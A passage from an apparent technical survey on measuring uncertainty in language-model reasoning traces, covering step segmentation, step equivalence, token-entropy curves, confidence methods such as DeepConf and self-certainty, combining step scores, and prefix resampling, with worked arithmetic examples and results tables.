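This chance may differ from the model's own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) makes this point about scores from separate models trained to check steps. For example, we can use a calculator to establish with certainty that "17 × 20 = 330" is wrong, regardless of the probability the model gave it.

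#### Effect on the final answer

One can also ask how much a step changes the answer the model will reach. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reproduces a method that samples five continuations after each step and computes the entropy of their final answers. The fall in entropy from one step to the next is then a measure of the step's effect. It misses steps that move the model from one certain answer to another, however, because the entropy is zero both before and after. Comparing the answer probabilities directly avoids this:

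effect(sᵢ) = ½ Σ |p(a | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) − p(a | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)|

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the result is between 0 and 1. Suppose ten new continuations from "17 × 20 = 330" give 408 twice and 398 eight times. The model gets 398 by computing 17 × 4 = 68 correctly and adding it to 330. All ten original traces gave 408, so the estimated effect of the step is 0.8.

#### Variety among whole explanations

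The fifth quantity describes a set of explanations rather than a single step. It can be defined as the entropy over step contents or as the average distance between pairs of explanations. In the example, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the distance is 0 for explanations with the same step contents and 1 otherwise, the average distance is 0.64, because 29 of the 45 pairs differ.

The next table compares the other four quantities for the three first steps.

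| Quantity | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 25 = 425 | 17 × 20 = 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the step (nats) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share of resamples that repeat the step | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of resamples that do not contradict it | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Validity | valid | valid | invalid |
| Effect on the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The invalid step has the lowest stability only because the error is rare. If the model wrote 330 nine times out of ten, the wrong step would look stable and the right one doubtful, as happens with consistent errors in answers. A valid but rare first step, such as "10 × 24 = 240" in one trace of ten, would be repeated as rarely as the error. The effect on the answer doesn't measure validity either. Both valid steps have an effect of 0 because the model would have reached 408 anyway.

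### Where a step begins and ends

All the quantities for individual steps depend on how one divides the trace into steps. *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Researchers have treated each token or sentence as a step, split the trace at blank lines or at special markers that the model inserts, or had a second model choose the divisions. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) starts a new step at words that signal a correction or a change of direction. *StepWiser* (2025) starts a new step when the purpose of the reasoning changes, for example from solving for a variable to checking the result.

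Most researchers split a reasoning trace into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This rule takes little compute and is repeatable, but it depends on how a model formats its text. A model asked to divide the trace could follow the meaning better, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that the boundaries change from one attempt to the next and that the model may alter the text while dividing it.

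Cochran's reproduction shows how much the rule for splitting a trace into steps can matter. The prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the program looked for blank lines between steps. Traces from one Mistral model had a median of 2 steps under the blank-line rule and 8 when every new line started a step. For a Qwen model, the medians were 7 and 25. The blank-line rule also left 14 percent of the Mistral model's school mathematics problems with fewer than two usable steps, so Cochran had to exclude them.

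Some results change little when the rule for dividing a trace into steps changes. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) divided 100 traces both by paragraph and by sentence. Splitting by sentence raised the average number of units from 112 to 182, but the shares of different kinds of reasoning changed by at most about 6 percentage points. Measures that combine steps depend more on the rule. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being valid, a trace with two steps has a 90 percent chance of being entirely valid, and a trace with eight has a 66 percent chance. The 95 percent figure therefore can't hold for the same text divided both ways.

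Step boundaries can even hide an error. If the invalid trace in the example had been the single line "17 × 24 = 330 + 78 = 408", every equality in it would be true. The false statements appear only when the model writes out the two products as separate claims.

### When two steps are the same

Measuring stability or variety requires a way to tell whether two steps mean the same thing. In *GUT*, Liang and colleagues consider three. A language model can judge whether the steps are equivalent, but this takes a lot of computation and its answer can vary. Embedding similarity requires choosing an embedding model and a threshold. They prefer mutual entailment, the test used in semantic entropy, because a small entailment model needs little computation and always gives the same result for the same pair of steps.

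Under the strict logical definition of entailment, a statement that is true in every possible situation follows from any statement. "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 25 = 425" are both true in every situation, so they entail each other. A perfect entailment test would therefore put every correct mathematical step in one group and exclude "17 × 20 = 330", so it would test whether steps are correct rather than whether they mean the same thing. In practice, entailment models respond to the ordinary meaning of the words and will probably keep the two correct steps apart, but the strict definition does not justify separating them.

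Logicians have the same difficulty with formal proofs, even though a computer can check every step. David Hilbert considered including the question in his 1900 list of mathematical problems. *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014) quotes his proposal to keep working on two proofs until each has been derived from the other, or until it is clear how their conditions differ. Later logicians proposed exact criteria. One criterion counts two proofs as the same if removing all detours from them leaves identical results, called normal forms. Another compares diagrams of how the parts of each proof connect. *A New Conjecture About Identity of Proofs* (2021) notes that these two criteria can give incompatible verdicts.

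*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance and compares 19 ways to measure it. The main test uses proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies the primes in a finite list, adds 1, and takes a prime factor of the result, which can't be on the list. Furstenberg's proof uses topology, the study of properties such as openness and continuity. Measures based on the earlier results each proof relies on place the two far apart, while measures based on what each proof computes place them close together, because both produce the same missing prime from a given list.

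In the proof language Lean, differently written versions of the same argument never had matching normal forms, while Lean's own rule treats any two proofs of a theorem as identical. Nikolaou recommends reporting several distances instead of one number. Reasoning traces are even harder to compare, because they have no exact syntax and may contain errors.

### Dependence and revision

Steps also build on each other. The entropy of a whole trace is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given the steps before it:

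H(s₁, …, sₙ | x) = Σ H(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

In the example, the first step accounts for all 0.94 nats. Every later step has zero entropy because, within the sample, the first step determines the rest. Even the wrong step "17 × 4 = 78" has zero entropy, because it is the only continuation of "17 × 20 = 330" among the ten traces. Low entropy at a later step may therefore mean only that an earlier step determined it.

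Validity also depends on earlier steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to check it. A native error is a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. An accumulation error is a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. In the invalid trace, the two products are native errors and "330 + 78 = 408" is an accumulation error. The addition and its result are correct, but both premises are false.

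Whether that last step is marked wrong depends on convention. A checker that looks only at the addition would accept it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error as a fact to advance the argument. A step that merely restates the error, without strengthening the wrong conclusion, counts as correct. Researchers with different conventions will count different numbers of errors in the same trace, and a forecast that is well calibrated under one convention may be badly calibrated under another.

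A model can also correct a step later in its reasoning. It might write "17 × 20 = 330. No, that is 340" and continue correctly. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which gave models partial solutions with planted errors, found that some models labelled the error as a typo, recomputed the value and reached the right answer. The first statement is still false, but it has little effect on the answer if the model reliably repairs it. Mukherjee and colleagues' premise links handle this case fairly well, since the final sum relies on 340 and nothing relies on 330. But those links require a complete trace, so a system that scores steps as the model writes them has to score the error before the correction appears.

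### Several valid routes and no reference trace

A problem can have many valid solutions. If the reference trace for 17 × 24 is 340 + 68, a strict comparison would mark 425 − 17 as wrong. Adding more reference traces helps with arithmetic, but no list can cover every valid argument in law or medicine.

Checking each step against its own premises requires no reference trace, but it does require a reliable checker. Such checkers exist for arithmetic and formal proofs but not for most arguments in ordinary language. Even in mathematics, Mukherjee and colleagues rely on language models to find the premises and check the steps. They still found that restricting each check to the premises improved accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

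Marking only the final answer is easy, but it can misjudge the steps because the answer may not depend on them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes derivations that jump to a correct answer that the preceding steps don't support. The models could often produce the correct answer without writing any reasoning, and the paper suggests that memorised answers are a significant cause of these jumps. In the 17 × 24 example, the two errors may have cancelled by luck, or the model may have recalled 408 and written 78 to make the sum work. The text alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

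### Definitions by cause, structure and objective

Ou and colleagues define reasoning uncertainty as variation in intermediate steps and conclusions that results from four more basic sources: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure. Uncertainty from these sources can build up over successive steps. The definition explicitly includes traces that reach the same conclusion by inconsistent reasoning, so it covers the example. But it doesn't separate a valid alternative from an error, because sampling from the token probabilities produces both the choice of 25 and the slip to 330. It also provides no formula for the uncertainty of a single step.

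*Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's uncertainty by the structure of several explanations of its answer, taking all their steps into account. A step consists of two statements and the sub-question that leads from one to the other, so each explanation forms a graph. The score is the variance of the distances between these graphs, not their average, so it would be zero if every pair of explanations were equally far apart, however large the distance.

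The graph in *GUT* instead merges equivalent steps from all the sampled traces. One of its scores is the sum of the token uncertainties of the steps at the stage with the most alternatives. In the example, the first stage has three alternatives, and it would still have three if 240 + 168 replaced 330 + 78. Neither graph records which branch is valid.

The most general definition is that of Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*. They represent every possible prompt, output and interpretation as paths through one tree of tokens. An analyst then makes two choices. A filter selects the part of the tree to study, such as complete outputs to a fixed prompt. An objective o(v, v′) gives a non-negative score for how far two texts agree in the respect that matters, which could be their wording, their meaning, their logical steps or whether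 they are correct. For texts that pass a yes-or-no filter, the objective-weighted probability is

p_o(v) = Σ o(v, v′) p(v′) / Z

The sum runs over all the texts v′, and Z is the total of these sums over all v, so that the resulting values add up to 1. The objective-weighted entropy is the entropy of these values. The framework works token by token, but Herbold and Lemmerich suggest extending it to treat whole passages as units, which the example requires.

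If the objective is 1 for traces with identical contents and 0 otherwise, the three versions keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the objective is instead 1 for traces with the same method, the two versions that split 24 into 20 and 4 each receive their combined probability of 0.6, and the other receives 0.4. Dividing by the total of 1.6 gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.08 nats. The entropy rises even though the objective now ignores a difference between traces, because the formula gives each member of a group the probability of the whole group. Counting each group once gives the expected 0.67 nats.

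Apart from this complication, the framework is useful for stating what a measure means, because it requires the analyst to say what varies and which differences matter. Papers on step uncertainty often leave both implicit. The analyst still has to choose the objective and, if it is "uses the same logical steps", decide when two steps are the same.

### Choosing a quantity for a purpose

One largely correct reply to all these problems is that a definition only has to serve a purpose. We can find a miscalculation or decide when to sample again without knowing what step uncertainty really is. Herbold and Lemmerich take a similar view when they recommend yes-or-no grouping for tasks with clearly separate categories and graded similarity for tasks such as essays, where quality is a matter of degree. By that rule, grouping suits final answers to mathematics problems, and graded similarity suits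 most written explanations.

| Purpose | Suitable quantity | What to test it against |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to trust the final answer | Spread of answers across traces | Correct answers |
| Finding a faulty step | Chance that the step is valid, given its premises | Steps marked by people or a proof checker |
| Choosing where to sample alternatives | Spread over the next words | Accuracy gained from the extra samples |
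| Checking whether confident wording matches the model's behaviour | Stability when resampled | Ratings of how confident the wording sounds |
| Finding the steps that determine the answer | Effect on the final answer | Answers after someone changes the step |
| Learning how many approaches a model uses | Variety among explanations, grouped by method | People's grouping of the methods |

Most of these quantities still need a rule for where steps begin and end or for when two steps count as the same, but knowing the purpose of the measurement helps in choosing the rule. Someone looking for miscalculations should divide the trace finely enough that each product is a separate claim, while someone counting methods can treat the whole calculation as one unit.

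Evidence that a score works for one purpose also doesn't show that it works for another. *GUT* tests how well a graph score separates right final answers from wrong ones. A high result supports using the score to decide which answers to trust, but not to locate faulty steps. On a set of problems like 17 × 24, where every trace reaches the right answer, such a test would have no wrong answers to detect, even if some steps were faulty.

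Two scores can disagree without either being faulty. Gani and colleagues applied three confidence estimates, based on hidden states, token probabilities and resampling, to the same traces. For one 32-billion-parameter model on difficult exam questions, the estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. They differ partly because their scales differ, but they also measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

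## Reading token probabilities along a reasoning trace

The spread of probability over possible next tokens takes the least extra computation of the quantities in the previous section. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can measure this spread as entropy and plot it from the first token of a trace to the last. Several methods turn this curve into a score that predicts fairly well whether the final answer is right. There is much less evidence that the curve can locate a faulty step.

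### From a curve to a score

The usual procedure is to record the entropy, or some measure of confidence, at each token, split the trace into steps or fixed windows, summarise each with a single number, and combine those numbers into a score for the trace. Which trace looks more certain can depend on how the numbers are combined. For example, one trace might have a mean entropy of 0.20 nats in each of four windows, while another has 0.05, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05. The second trace looks more certain if the score is the average (0.16 nats) or the last window, but less certain if the score is the highest-entropy window.

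Researchers also differ on which tokens to count. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) scores a step in mathematics by averaging confidence over only the tokens in mathematical expressions. *ARES* (2025) counts high-entropy tokens only if they are words such as "but" or "therefore", and leaves out digits. The first paper uses its score to judge whether a model can write the next step correctly, while the second uses its count to measure how much the model explores.

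Cutting the trace at blank lines tends to make short steps look more uncertain than long ones. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured entropy in wrong solutions to competition problems and found it consistently high just after a blank line and near zero at a typical position. Blank lines made up only 2 to 3 percent of positions, but 18 to 35 percent of the most uncertain positions were within two tokens of one. High entropy at the start of a step raises the step's average more when the step is short. If the first token of every step has an entropy of 1.5 nats and the rest have 0.1, a ten-token step averages 0.24 nats and a fifty-token step averages 0.13.

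### Self-certainty and DeepConf

A model is least certain when it gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measures how far the model's distribution is from that extreme, averaged over the n tokens of an output:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × p(j | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

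Here V is the size of the vocabulary and j runs over its tokens. On mathematics problems with clear answers, choosing the most certain trace was less accurate than a majority vote. The researchers therefore combined the two by ranking N traces by self-certainty and giving (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes to the trace with rank r. Suppose the two most certain of five traces reach answer B and the other three reach A. A wins the ordinary vote (p = 0) by 3 to 2, but B wins by 9 to 6 when p = 1.

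DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses only the k most probable tokens at each position:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(j)

With k at 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. The score is higher in the first case because a confident model leaves little probability for the second token, and the logarithm of a small number is large and negative. But ten equally likely tokens score almost as high, at 2.30, with k at 2, so k has to be large enough to include tokens beyond the plausible alternatives.

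Fu and colleagues average C over overlapping windows of up to 2,048 tokens so that short passages of low confidence stay visible. They score a trace by its lowest window, by the mean of its lowest tenth of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. They then discard the lowest-scoring traces and choose an answer by a confidence-weighted vote over the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent with 512 traces per problem, each scored by its last 2,048 tokens. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

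| Model and benchmark | One trace | Majority vote | Keeping the top 90% | Keeping the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 68.9 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

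Keeping only the most confident tenth of traces beat the majority vote in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any traces changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the gains seem to come from the filtering. Filtering lowered accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, which Fu and colleagues attribute to confident traces with wrong answers. Each of these competitions has only 30 problems, so the 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B is more convincing than the widely quoted rise from 97.0 to 99.9 percent, which amounts to less than one problem.

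The window score can also save computation. After 16 complete traces for a problem, the system sets a threshold and abandons any later trace whose current window score falls below it. The system also stops sampling once the weighted vote is nearly unanimous. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this reduced token use from 323 million to 49 million, and accuracy was slightly higher than with a majority vote.

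A DeepConf window of 2,048 tokens can contain dozens of reasoning steps, and it is longer than the average school mathematics trace in Yu and colleagues' tests. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reduced the window to 64 tokens when applying DeepConf to shorter problems.

### Doubt or a choice of wording

Entropy is very unevenly distributed along a trace. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated for AIME problems. About half were below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two words. The tokens with the highest average entropy were often words that link or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest average entropy completed words, code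 or mathematical expressions.

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, because the choice of token there can send the reasoning in different directions. They varied the sampling temperature separately for forks and for other tokens, and found that lowering it at forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. They also trained models by reinforcement learning using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 and 11 points higher on AIME 2025 than one trained on all tokens.

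These experiments show that high-entropy tokens matter as a group, but an individual high-entropy token may not affect the course of the reasoning. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), one high-entropy position was a choice between "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified the tokens used to plan a solution and found that most had high entropy, but that fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Most high-entropy tokens reflected only variation in phrasing.

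Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate some of this variation exactly. They list connectives and formatting tokens in advance. If g is the probability that the next token is on the list, the entropy at that position is

H = H(g) + g × H(connective) + (1 − g) × H(content)

Given a list of tokens such as "Wait" and "So", the entropy at a position can be split into three terms. The first is the entropy of the choice between a listed token and any other. The other two are the entropies within each group, weighted by the group's probability, and the one for unlisted tokens is the content term. Suppose a model gives "Wait" and "So" probabilities of 0.25 each and "12" a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 1.04 nats, but the content term is zero because "12" is the only unlisted candidate. At another position, "12" and "7" each have a probability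 of 0.5. The entropy there is only 0.69 nats, but all of it is in the content term. A method that selects the position with the highest entropy would choose the first, although the model's uncertainty about the result is at the second.

In models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting drove the entropy at 26 to 41 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. At least some of this entropy reflects more than wording. In one distilled model, the connective shared 0.81 nats of mutual information with the first content token after it, so "wait" and "thus" tend to lead to different continuations. High entropy in a trace is therefore best read as a sign that the text could continue in several ways, all of which may be correct, as with the choice between 17 × 20 and 17 × 25.

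### The shape of the whole curve

A summary of the entire curve may be more informative than individual peaks. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* records three quantities at every token: the entropy, p(1 − p) where p is the chosen token's probability, and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This estimate is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how strongly the probability would respond to small changes in the model's parameters. The method computes all three quantities for both the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves. It describes each curve by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line.

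The resulting 30 features are combined by a logistic regression trained on traces labelled by whether their answers were right. The table compares its AUROC on new traces from five small models with that of self-certainty, which needs no training. ProntoQA consists of small logic puzzles.

| Model | Curve features, GSM8K | Self-certainty, GSM8K | Curve features, ProntoQA | Self-certainty, ProntoQA |
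|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The results on school mathematics are good, with an AUROC of up to 0.80 from the first 300 tokens alone. On the logic puzzles, the results for two of the five models were close to chance. In wrong traces, uncertainty was generally higher throughout and fell less. How closely uncertainty followed a straight line was a less consistent sign, because correct traces fit a line better for Llama 3.1, but incorrect traces did for the models trained to reason.

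*InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with different models and harder problems. Entropy fell further and ended lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones, although the decline was weaker for two Qwen3 models on some datasets. *ERR+* (2026) also reports sharper declines in correct traces. The evidence is fairly consistent that the entropy curve is related to whether the final answer is correct, at least in mathematics.

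### From the trace to the single step

Testing whether entropy can also locate errors requires traces with the wrong steps marked. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from school to olympiad level, each labelled with its earliest wrong step or as correct throughout. A step can be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification.

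The benchmark leaves later steps unlabelled, so no one has to decide how to mark a valid step that relies on an earlier error. In the invalid trace for 17 × 24, the label would mark "17 × 20 = 330" but not the second error, "17 × 4 = 78".

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions, and three of at most five had to agree. About 30 percent of solutions did not reach this agreement and were left out, so the errors in the benchmark are probably clearer than those in ordinary traces. Even among solutions with correct final answers, the share with an error rose from 3.5 percent for school mathematics to 51.8 percent for the hardest set.

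Wei and colleagues used these labels to test whether good steps reduce the model's uncertainty. They subtracted each step's mean entropy from that of the step before, then compared correct steps with first errors, leaving out everything after the first error. Across five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, the drop in entropy distinguished the two with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

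Several factors may explain why entropy works for traces but not for steps. Averaging over a trace removes much of the noise in individual steps. A hard problem may also raise the entropy of every step and make an error somewhere more likely. Comparing traces captures these differences in difficulty, while subtracting the entropy of neighbouring steps largely cancels them. Finally, the entropy at the position of a slip is the same whether the model then writes 340 or 330.

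The test is limited because the five models read solutions that other models had written, so their entropies may differ from those of the models that made the errors. Wei and colleagues also report results only for the change in entropy, and another step score might do better. But an example from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* suggests that the problem is more general. Asked how much more likely one event was than another, Qwen3 wrongly chose a ratio instead of a difference. The epistemic curve rose to 2.4 times the local average at that point. But it had many other peaks, the largest at the start of the trace and at the heading for the final answer, so no one could have located the error from the curve alone.

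Reading the text of a solution works much better for finding its first error than using token probabilities. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), language models checking solutions found the exact first error in 46 to 81 percent of faulty ProcessBench solutions, depending on the model and the method.

### Combining step scores

Even if each step had a reliable probability of being valid, the result would depend on how these probabilities were combined. For ten steps at 0.95 each, the product is 0.60 and the mean is 0.95. If errors are independent, the product is the chance that the whole trace is valid. The mean is the expected share of valid steps. Nine steps at 1 and one at 0.5 also have a mean of 0.95, but their product is 0.5.

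Steps in a trace are not independent, because later ones use the results of earlier ones. Without knowing how errors depend on each other, one can give only a range for the probability that all steps are valid, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all valid) ≤ min pᵢ

If each of ten steps has a 0.95 chance of being valid, the chance that all ten are valid is between 0.50 and 0.95. The lower end applies if no two errors occur together, and the upper end applies if errors always occur together, as when a single misreading of the question spoils every step. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which combines confidence in the separate claims behind an AI agent's answer, found that the product worked better overall than either bound, even though the product treats the claims as independent. The product is exact if each pᵢ is the chance that a step is valid given that all earlier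 steps are valid. Token probabilities don't provide that chance, because they depend on the earlier text whether or not it is valid.

The product of the step confidences is too low when a trace repeats itself, because the repeated steps are not independent. If a model states the same doubtful claim five times, with a confidence of 0.8 each time, the product is 0.33, but repeating the claim doesn't make it less likely to be true. The mean is too high when confident steps follow from a doubtful one. If the first step has a confidence of 0.4 and the next nine have 0.95, the mean is 0.90, even though the later steps may all depend on the first.

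Giving more weight to important steps could help, but confidence doesn't identify them. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) divided Qwen3-8B's steps on AIME problems into informative, irrelevant and repetitive ones, and found that the confidence distributions of the three groups overlapped heavily. Attention from the final answer to each step was a better indicator of importance, averaging about three times as high for informative steps as for irrelevant ones.

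Self-correction is also a problem for both rules. If a model writes 330 and then corrects it to 340, the probability that every step is valid is zero, but the final answer may well be right. The abandoned step also lowers the mean. Token scores can penalise the correction itself, too. Fu and colleagues describe repeated low-confidence words such as "wait" as a disruption that leads to later errors, whereas *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) associates high entropy at "wait" and "check" with the model rechecking its work. Both can be true in different traces, so a drop in confidence may come before either an error or a correction.

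### Carrying uncertainty forward

The recurrent confidence chain, or RCC, updates a running score as the trace proceeds instead of combining all the steps at the end. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, designed it to stop confident later steps from hiding early doubt. The method first compares the hidden states of the tokens in neighbouring steps and keeps only the strongly related pairs. The step's own score, qᵢ, is the average probability of the tokens in step i that remain linked to the step before. The running confidence is then

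pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

where δ sets the weight of the current step. The last value serves as the confidence in the final answer.

With δ at 0.4, a first step at 0.4 followed by one at 0.95 gives a running confidence of 0.62, so the low first step still has a large effect. After nine steps at 0.95, the running confidence is 0.94, which is higher than the plain mean of 0.90. The first step's weight is multiplied by 0.6 with each new step and is only 1 percent by the tenth. Unless δ is small, RCC therefore hides early low confidence in a long trace, which is the fault it was meant to correct.

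Mao and Venkat tested RCC on Chinese university entrance mathematics and on questions about cause and effect. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, RCC had an expected calibration error of 3.6 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the average token probability and 12.2 percent for self-consistency. RCC had the lowest calibration error in three of four combinations of model and dataset. They do not report AUROC, so it is unclear how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They also state a temperature of 0 for all tests, which would make every self-consistency sample identical if it applied there too. Gani and colleagues instead use the running values as confidence in individual steps, to compare with resampling.

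A single running number has a more basic limit: it can show that an earlier conclusion is doubtful, but not what the alternative was. LProp, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), keeps the alternatives. It addresses a chain of AI agents in which one agent passes its conclusion to the next. Along with the conclusion, LProp passes a list of candidate answers, a weight for each, and a vector derived from the model's hidden states. When new evidence arrives, it revises the weights:

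new weight(i) ∝ [(1 − α) × old weight(i) + α × evidence(i)] × exp(ρᵢ)

Here evidence(i) is the probability of candidate i based on the new evidence, α sets how much evidence(i) counts, and ρᵢ is a learned correction. Suppose the first agent gives A a weight of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the new evidence gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. With α at 0.5 and no correction, the weights become 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the answer changes from A to B. If the first agent had passed on only "A, 60 percent", the next agent would not have received the information that B was the alternative.

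Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other ways of passing on uncertainty, using two models and four sets of questions. LProp had the highest AUROC for every combination of model and question set. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.80 on yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. Its answers were also more accurate, and it used the fewest tokens. Part of the advantage may come from training, because LProp learns its updates from questions with known answers. The tests covered evidence passed between agents, not successive steps within one trace. The weights also describe candidate answers, so applying the same idea to a reasoning step would require a list of alternative steps, which a single trace does not contain.

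## Resampling from the middle of a reasoning trace

A finished trace shows only one of the ways the model might have continued at each step. Prefix resampling draws new continuations from a chosen point, and one can then compare their next steps or final answers.

### Next steps and final answers

Suppose an exhibition is open every day from 28 March to 10 April, and a model has to count the days. The correct answer is 14. One trace reaches this answer in three steps, and a researcher then samples 100 continuations from just before each step.

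| Step in the original trace | Continuations that repeat the step | Continuations that end at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| "March has 31 days." | 100 | 60 |
| "Both dates count, so March has 4 open days." | 60 | 60 |
| "April has 10, and 4 + 10 = 14." | 50 | 90 |

The first step is perfectly stable, although at that point the model is still far from certain to reach 14. The third step is the least stable, because half the continuations list the dates instead of adding, but nearly all of them reach 14. The third step therefore looks the most doubtful when we compare next steps, but comparing final answers shows that the second step did the most to determine the result.

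*Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) found a similar separation using token probabilities instead of resampling. Sentences that were hard to predict could still make the final answer easier to recover.

Some versions of the method save computation by comparing final answers, which are usually easier to compare than steps. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) limits each completion to 150 tokens and extracts only the final number. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a whole trace at a fixed fraction of its length, regenerates the rest, and checks whether the same answer returns. Correct answers return more often than wrong ones. For example, if correct answers returned 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 50 percent, and the model was right on 70 percent of questions, an answer that returned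 would have an 81 percent chance of being right, and one that changed would have a 32 percent chance.

### Forks at single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token to find out whether a single word can change the outcome. They first generated one answer greedily with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each position they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent, and drew 30 completions after each. A second model extracted the final answers. The outcome distribution at position t is the average over the candidate tokens w:

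oₜ = Σ p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) oₜ,w

where oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". Nearly all the probability then moved to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Confidence in the final answer was about 40 percent at the first token and close to 100 percent at the last.

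Bigelow and colleagues took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the outcome distribution. They found at least one change in 63 percent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43 percent on exam questions, 27 percent on school mathematics and none on coin-flip puzzles. Some changes came at unexpected places. In one school mathematics problem, there were two changes, both at opening brackets.

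They also estimated how often sampling would avoid every token that leads to a very different outcome distribution. If hₜ is the chance of drawing such a token at position t, the chance of avoiding them all is

S = Π (1 − hₜ)

Small risks add up, so a risk of 1.5 percent at each of 100 tokens lowers S to 0.22. Averages for the seven tasks ranged from 0.13 to 0.33. The formula printed in the paper is slightly different and would rise along the trace, but the reported curves fall, as this standard form predicts.

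The size of individual jumps is less certain, because the method weights each completion by its probability. The model had already drawn the completions in proportion to their probability, so this counts probability twice and gives short, predictable completions extra influence. *Forking Fast* (2026) instead treats the answers after each token as simple counts. With S completions per token, the estimated share of answer k then has a variance of

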